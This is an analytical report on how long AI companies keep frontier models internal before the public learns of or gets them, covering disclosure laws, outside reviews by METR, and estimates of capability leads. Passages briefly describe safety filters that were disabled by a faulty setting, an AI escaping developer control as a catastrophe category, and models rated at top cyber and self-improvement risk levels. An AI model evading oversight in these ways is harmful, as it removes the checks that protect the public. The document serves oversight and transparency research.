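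Anthropic has to bring in an independent reviewer only when two conditions both hold. First, a model must be able to replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or must plausibly have helped to double the pace of AI progress. Second, the public version of the report must omit so much that readers could not judge the conclusions for themselves. Model 2 scored 62.8% against a threshold of 85%, and Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, so the first condition was not met. The trust can ask for a review at any time, but Zvi reported that it had not done so for the August report.

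When an independent review takes place, the reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and sees almost everything. The reviewer may publish criticism, including of the redactions, but may not reveal confidential details such as a model's size or cost.

Outside review has already had some effect. METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that tested GPT-4, read the redacted parts of the 2025 pilot and commented on whether Anthropic was right to remove them. It later examined the February report's section on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the report. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic had presented the available evidence, but it wanted the surveys of how staff use the models to have larger samples and more precise answer choices.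 It also said that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

The review was slow, however. METR was still working from the report as it stood on 27 April. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.6 was no longer the company's best model.

Even an honest risk report can be wrong if neither its authors nor its reviewers have noticed a problem. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping someone to make a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". At the time, a faulty setting had switched off the filters against such help for outside contractors. About 50,000 people used the models without these filters between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting also stopped the system from recording anything the filters would have caught. A later search of the saved conversations found no sign of misuse, but the public did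 not see the correction to the February assessment until August.

### METR's test of four companies' models

METR also tested internal models directly for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. The tests covered these models and publicly available ones as they stood between 16 February and 16 March 2026, but the report's executive summary does not quantify the gap between the two groups.

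A measurement of the gap between internal and public models can depend on a difference of a few days. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, the ninth day of that period, and the public learned of the model ten days after the period ended. If Anthropic still had to give METR access to its best model at that point, METR was testing Mythos Preview while almost everyone else was unaware of it. If METR tested in the first week, it would have had Opus 4.6, which anyone could already buy.

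The terms of the pilot favoured the companies. Each could withdraw without the public finding out until it approved the release of its private information. Each could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers are unlikely to learn from the pilot which company's internal models were furthest ahead of its products.

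METR acknowledged these compromises, explaining that its work depends on good relations with the companies and that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A reader of the announcement objected that METR needs the relationship more than the companies do. That is true, but the companies had no right to approve the final publication, unlike in some earlier arrangements. The result is better evidence than a company's own account of its models, though it is limited to what four willing companies were prepared to reveal. METR plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

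### What the law requires

Anthropic can change its own policy with its board's approval, and METR can test internal models only when companies invite it. Laws are harder to avoid, but most of what they require companies to report about internal use goes to officials, not the public.

| Rule | What companies report about internal use | How often | To whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
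| California's SB 53 | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The company's general safety plan, but not the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The general safety plan |
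| The EU's code of practice | How the company uses a model it is selling, including to develop other models | Before release, then at least every six months for its most capable models | The European Commission's AI Office | A summary, if the risks call for one |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the plan must cover models they use only internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through causes such as a biological weapon or an AI that escapes its developer's control. Companies must also publish a report when they release a new model, but not for models they use only internally.

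The regular summaries of risk from internal use are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. State officials may have learned about Model 2 before the public did, if Anthropic's summary was detailed enough. The law that requires the summaries also forbids companies to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives outside readers more reason to rely on a risk report than on an informal remark to journalists.

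New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to California's law. The most noticeable difference is that companies will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

The European code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta has refused. The code requires more detail than the American laws, but its main duties begin when a company prepares to put a model on the European market. The Act largely exempts models that a company uses only for research and development. Model 2 would probably have come to the AI Office's attention only through its part in building another model that Anthropic wanted to sell in Europe.

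Companies have some good reasons to keep this information confidential. A public list of a model's dangerous abilities could help criminals, and a detailed account of a new training run could help competitors. Those reasons apply much less to a model's existence, the date staff started using it, or its score on a test whose questions remain secret. Anthropic published the existence and test scores of Model 2 without any obvious harm, so a legislator could reasonably ask other companies to do the same.

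In September 2026, several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that committed them to stronger internal controls. According to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' controls are due a month later, so the auditors will be hired before they have standards to audit against. How much outsiders learn about unreleased models from this arrangement will depend on whether the auditors examine those models and whether anyone publishes the findings.

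## How long the delays lasted, compared across cases

California and the EU collect some information about internal use, but neither requires companies to publish the date their staff began using a model. Comparing delays therefore means piecing the dates together from launch documents, papers, leaks and published proofs. Four more OpenAI models add to the sample.

### Voice Engine, Sora, o3 and Astra

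Voice Engine imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI developed it in late 2022 and began using it for ChatGPT's preset voices on 25 September 2023. That day, OpenAI said the model could work from a few seconds of someone's speech, but did not name it. OpenAI named it in March 2024 but gave the copying feature only to a few partners, for fear of impersonation. A year later, OpenAI still had not released the feature.

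Sora makes video from written descriptions. OpenAI presented it on 15 February 2024 and gave it to safety testers and some artists and film-makers. OpenAI released a faster version on 9 December to paying ChatGPT subscribers in the United States and many other countries.

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Subscribers to the most expensive ChatGPT plan had been using a version of it in the deep research tool since 2 February. The model released in April differed somewhat from the one announced in December and scored lower on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles featured in the announcement.

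Astra is the only one of the four whose release OpenAI publicly slowed. The public heard of it around 1 August 2026, when OpenAI credited ten mathematical proofs to it. At about the same time, The Information reported that Altman had been showing the model to federal officials in Washington, according to Gizmodo. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level on its scale of hacking ability. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for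 this reason.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, but that its safeguards were now good enough for a release. It gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. Customers on the $100 and $200 monthly plans began getting it the next day (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*), and the $20 plan was next, according to a 5 September report (Küstür, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra artık ChatGPT Plus’a geliyor*). The strongest hacking abilities went only to a small group of testers, which Fortune (2026) reported included the US government. (GPT-6.2 Astra is a later model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November.)

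The public waited about five weeks for Astra, less than for most of the other models, even though OpenAI had deliberately delayed it. The wait can be short despite a delay if a company discloses the model late. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) put the delay to parts of the model's development and release at "several weeks", and without it Astra might have gone on sale almost as soon as the public heard of it. How long OpenAI had the model before August is unknown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company now restricts a new Astra model to limited internal use before staff can use it widely as a coding agent, but gives no date for either step.

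### The dates side by side

Each delay in the table starts at the earliest date for which there is evidence of a working version. If the public got a successor or variant instead of the original model, the delay ends at that release. "So far" means up to 5 December 2026.

| Model | First working version | First public report | First known outside access | General availability | Quiet period | Waiting period | What ended the quiet |
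|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Unknown; project began around 2018 | 28 Jan 2020 | None | Never | At most 2 years | Never ended | Research paper |
| LaMDA | 2020, month unknown | 18 May 2021 | 25 Aug 2022 | Bard: 21 Mar 2023 with a waiting list, 10 May without | 4–16 months | 22–24 months | Demonstration on stage |
| First Claude | Spring 2022 | Apr 2022, unnamed | Feb 2023 | Feb 2023 on Poe; Jul 2023 from Anthropic, as Claude 2 | Little or none | 10–15 months | Research paper |
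| GPT-4 | Aug 2022 | 14 Mar 2023 | Aug 2022 | 14 Mar 2023 | About 7 months | None | Launch |
| Voice Engine | Late 2022 | 25 Sep 2023, unnamed | Autumn 2023 | None by Mar 2025 | About 10 months | At least 17 months | Company announcement |
| Q*, later o1 | Summer or autumn 2023 | 22 Nov 2023 | Unknown; demos in early 2024 | 12 Sep 2024 | A few months at most | 295 days | Press leak |
| Sora | Unknown | 15 Feb 2024 | 15 Feb 2024 | 9 Dec 2024 | Unknown | 298 days | Company announcement |
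| GPT-4o | Unknown | 29 Apr 2024 | Late Apr 2024 | 13 May 2024 | Unknown | 14 days | Anonymous public test |
| o3 | Unknown | 20 Dec 2024 | Dec 2024 | 16 Apr 2025 | Unknown | 117 days | Company announcement |
| AlphaEvolve | By May 2024 | 14 May 2025 | After the announcement | None at announcement | Over 12 months | Unfinished at announcement | Company announcement |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | Unknown | 19 Jul 2025 | Unknown | Similar ability by Mar 2026 | Unknown | About 8 months | Feat |
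| Google's Olympiad model | Unknown | 21 Jul 2025 | 1 Aug 2025 | Weaker variant, 1 Aug 2025 | Unknown | 11 days for the variant | Feat |
| Mythos Preview | 24 Feb 2026 | 26 Mar 2026 | By mid-Mar 2026 | 9 Jun 2026, as Fable 5 | 30 days | 75 days | Accident |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | About 1 Aug 2026 | By 3 Sep 2026 | 4–5 Sep 2026 | Unknown | About 5 weeks | Feat and press leak |
| Model 2 | By 15 Jul 2026 | 14 Aug 2026 | None known | None planned | At least 30 days | 113 days so far | Scheduled report |
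| Navier–Stokes model | 28 Aug 2026 or earlier | 8 Sep 2026 | None known | Unclear | 11 days or more | Perhaps 88 days so far | Feat |
| Claude version behind the Riemann proof | Probably between 10 Aug and 20 Nov 2026 | 20 Nov 2026 | None known | None known | At most 102 days | 15 days so far | Feat |

The start date of the Navier–Stokes model is uncertain. OpenAI wrote in September that the model's training began on 28 August, but *Path to Astra* says that OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run that day, having paused it after the Hugging Face incident in July. If this was the same run, some form of the model existed before the pause, and the 11-day figure is much too low. The end date is also uncertain, because GPT-6.2 Astra may have come out of that run. If it did, the public waited about 70 days for it, but OpenAI has not confirmed a link.

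The table omits several other 2026 models because the only public date for each is the day outsiders learned of it, which is not enough to calculate a delay. These include the model behind the Erdős counterexample, the Anthropic model that PSI used, and the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses.

### What came out early and what came out late

The quiet periods range from almost nothing for the first Claude to more than a year for AlphaEvolve and possibly LaMDA. Only Mythos Preview's quiet period has firm start and end dates. The waiting periods that have ended range from zero for GPT-4 to about two years for LaMDA.

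Research papers sometimes revealed a capability very early, as Anthropic's April 2022 paper did, but Google's paper on Meena may have come up to two years after the project began. The press learned about Q* within a few months, and Anthropic's unsecured file store exposed Mythos after 30 days. Companies' own announcements took much longer, at about seven months for GPT-4, ten for Voice Engine and more than twelve for AlphaEvolve.

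Part of this pattern follows from the way the periods are defined. A launch can end a quiet period only if no leak, paper or accident has already ended it, so the periods that end with launches tend to be long. If a reporter had found out about GPT-4 in October 2022, it would count here as a two-month quiet period ended by the press. Published proofs are biased towards short periods, because companies race each other to announce them.

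### Have the delays become shorter?

OpenAI's customers waited 295 days for o1, 298 for Sora, 117 for o3 and about 35 for Astra. These waits show a clear downward trend only if GPT-4 and GPT-4o are left out. Both came earlier, GPT-4 with no wait and GPT-4o with a wait of two weeks. Sora is also a different kind of product from the others, since video is expensive to generate and raises its own problems with copyright and fake footage.

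The total time from first working version to general availability is a better measure, because it doesn't depend on when the model became publicly known. It is known even roughly for only five models. LaMDA took more than two years, the first Claude at least nine months, o1 about ten to fourteen months, GPT-4 seven months and Mythos Preview three and a half months. The first four all existed by the end of 2023 and Mythos Preview dates from 2026, so this comparison has no completed case from 2024 or 2025.

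Delays have plausibly shortened. In 2022 nobody knew whether the public wanted a chatbot, and a company that waited lost little. Now a company that waits a few weeks can lose its lead. But five models from three companies are too few to establish a trend, and the only recent model's quiet period ended by accident.

### The models that never enter the count

A more basic problem with averaging these cases is that the average leaves out models that never became known. Suppose AI companies hold back ten models. Five leak after exactly one month, and the companies keep the other five for two years and never mention them. The true average time in secret is 12.5 months, but an outsider can average only the five known cases and will get one month. The outsider would get the same result if the hidden five had been kept for six weeks or ten years. Collecting more leaked cases does not help, because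 a hundred models that each leaked after one month would still average one month.

The sample could also be biased toward long delays, because people tend to investigate a delay when the product is famous or the wait was long, and rarely write about minor updates that were tested briefly. Epoch AI lists about 40 OpenAI models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Only two of them, GPT-4 and o1, have even a rough public estimate of when a working version first existed. The delays for the others may have been mostly short. However, the bias toward short delays is more worrying because it hides the models that outsiders most want to know about.

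The averages are also too short because some models are still unreleased. A wait that began in August 2026 can have lasted only about four months by early December, however long it eventually becomes. In the summer of 2022, this table would have had no figure for LaMDA's wait, which became the longest finished one here. Among the 2026 models, the two finished waits lasted 75 days and about 35 days. Model 2's wait has already reached 113 days, and no release is planned. Averaging only the finished waits would exclude Model 2 and make Anthropic and OpenAI look quicker than they are.

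A delay that hasn't ended is best given as a minimum. "At least 113 days" is less precise than an exact figure, but it will stay true whatever Anthropic decides.

### Turning a delay into a capability lead

A delay matters more when AI is improving quickly. The rate at which scores rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough way to allow for this. The index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI found that the best public score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with about 6 points a year before that.

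If a company improves its models steadily at the public rate, and always releases them after the same delay, its best internal model is ahead of its best public one by

lead = 14 × (delay in days ÷ 365).

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 105 days before the public got Fable 5. At 14 points per year, that delay corresponds to about 4 points (14 × 105 ÷ 365).

The formula did quite well in a rough check. Epoch scored Fable 5 at 162.5. Anthropic's own version of the index put Mythos Preview more than 1.5 points below Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. If the two versions of the index are comparable, Mythos Preview would have scored a little under 161. The best public model on 24 February was OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, at 156.2, so Mythos Preview's lead over all public models would have been at most about 4.8 points. Its lead over Anthropic's best public model, Opus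 4.6, would have been at most 6.

But the lead over the market did not last as long as the delay. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, with a score of 158.6, which removed about half of it. GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7, appears to have finished it off on 23 April, 47 days before Fable 5 came out. For that last month and a half Anthropic was still holding back a model, and in general ability the public was probably missing nothing. (Hacking was another matter.)

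All of these figures are uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for a typical recent model is about 3 points either way, or two and a half months of progress. If two models have independent errors of that size, the difference between their scores has an error of about 4.2 points, slightly more than the whole lead the formula gives for Mythos Preview. The index can detect a lead of a year, but it can't reliably distinguish a two-month lead from none.

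The formula fails badly when progress comes in jumps. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, and the best public score rose from 130.0 to 136.6. That was more than a year's progress at the earlier rate of 6 points a year. If OpenAI had already had a model that good for three months, the formula would put its lead over the summer at 1.5 points, when it would have been more than 6. The formula also underestimates GPT-4's lead. Seven months at the earlier rate comes to about 3.5 points, but in older data published by Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored 7 points above GPT-3.5, the best public model the data lists for August 2022.

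The right rate to use for 2024 is also somewhat uncertain, because the older analysis placed the acceleration in April of that year, not September. Depending on the rate, the ten-month wait for o1 corresponds to about 5 points or about 11.

The conversion also fails for specialised models such as Model 2, because the index averages over many skills. Model 2's lead of about 1.5 points over Mythos 5 was worth only five or six weeks of progress, despite its much larger lead on research problems. Added to Fable 5's score, those 1.5 points would give Model 2 about 164, almost exactly where Epoch's trend line stood in mid-July. By this measure Model 2 was an ordinary next step, though an Anthropic engineer who used it every day on research code might reasonably have seen a larger advance.

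A long delay also doesn't guarantee a lead. Epoch's older data include a few models that companies described in papers but never released. The best of them, Google's PaLM from April 2022, scored 114.6, about 4 points below GPT-3.5, which a competitor was already selling to developers. The ranges for the two scores overlap, so PaLM may have matched GPT-3.5, but it was probably no better.

Converting the delays from months to points does change whether they appear to have become less important. GPT-4's seven-month delay equaled about 3.5 points at the 2022–2023 rate of progress, and Mythos Preview's three and a half months equaled 4 points at the 2026 rate. Even if companies now hold models back for half as long, the public may be just as far behind in capability.

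### Barely ahead, six months ahead or far ahead

In June 2024 Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models inside the labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. People who follow the industry often guess that internal models are about six months ahead. In November 2026 Mills's sources described models far more powerful than any that OpenAI or Anthropic had released. These claims need not conflict, because they come from different years and refer to different things.

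Murati was in a better position to know than almost anyone, but her statement is the hardest to reconcile with what came out later. If the model in OpenAI's early 2024 Q* demos was close to o1-preview in capability, it was about 7 points ahead of GPT-4o, the free model at the time. That lead equals six months of progress at the later rate, or more than a year at the earlier rate.

She may have been thinking of general-purpose chatbots, in which case she was probably right. OpenAI's next major chatbot, GPT-4.5, did not come out until February 2025, and there is no sign that it was ready in June 2024. She might not have seen a reasoning prototype that needed a lot of computing power to answer a maths question as a model the public was missing. She was also making a case for her employer, which had just made its best chatbot free to everyone, and a large secret lead would have weakened that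 case.

The six-month figure is easier to test because a few later estimates can also be converted to months. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a forum post of best guesses about the start of April, compares public and internal models using METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80% reliability, the post puts the best public models at a bit over an hour and the best internal ones at a bit under two. METR found that time horizons doubled about every four months in 2024 and 2025, so this gap of less than one doubling comes to roughly three months.

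| Comparison | Date | Gap, in months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Olympiad model and its public models, on contest mathematics | July 2025 | About 8 |
| Mythos Preview and the best public model, on the general index | February 2026 | At most 4 |
| Best internal and best public models, by length of task | April 2026 | About 3 |
| Working inside an AI company and outside it, by Buck and Anders's guess | 2026 | 2.5 |
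| Model 2 and Fable 5, on the general index | July 2026 | A little over 1 |

Six months is therefore too long for general ability in the first half of 2026, and about right or too short for mathematics in 2025. People who use the figure may be remembering GPT-4, for which it was nearly correct, or the Olympiad, for which the company had announced a wait of several months. Some of the smaller estimates are guesses, and the others have wide margins of error. But they come from different methods and all fall between one and four months, so a general lead of six months or more is unlikely for the first half of 2026.

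The gap also differs between companies. *My picture of the present in AI* raises the possibility that Anthropic's public models were more useful to engineers than OpenAI's internal ones, and rates Google DeepMind's models as substantially worse at coding than either company's. If so, an OpenAI employee in spring 2026 could have had a better model than OpenAI's customers but a worse one than Anthropic's. The claim that internal models are ahead of public ones applies to the leading company and may be false for the second or third.

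A recent comparison gives a rough size to what the insiders of late 2026 called "far more powerful." Many people would say that Fable 5 was far more powerful than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The difference on Epoch's index was 7.5 points, or a little over six months of progress. If these employees meant a step of about that size, their description matches the informal guess.

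They may have meant a larger gap. They spoke a week after OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the public models they were comparing against were probably new and strong. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Astra as the "first externally released model" to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, which leaves open the possibility that an unreleased model reached it earlier. The proofs from September to November also show a large lead in mathematics over anything the public had in the summer. However, Model 2, the last internal model with public scores, was barely ahead in general, so a very large gap in November would have had to open in about four months.

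That could have happened, since o1 produced a jump of that kind in 2024. The lead may instead have been modest in ordinary work and frightening only in mathematics and hacking. If so, Mills's sources and Anthropic's August report could both be right.

Releasing one of the models these employees were worried about may not settle the question, because its general score could still fall within the range Epoch AI expected. Epoch's trend line, extended past the end of its data in August, reaches about 169 in early December, and the 90% range for the next record-breaking model is 165 to 175. A six-month lead is only 7 points.
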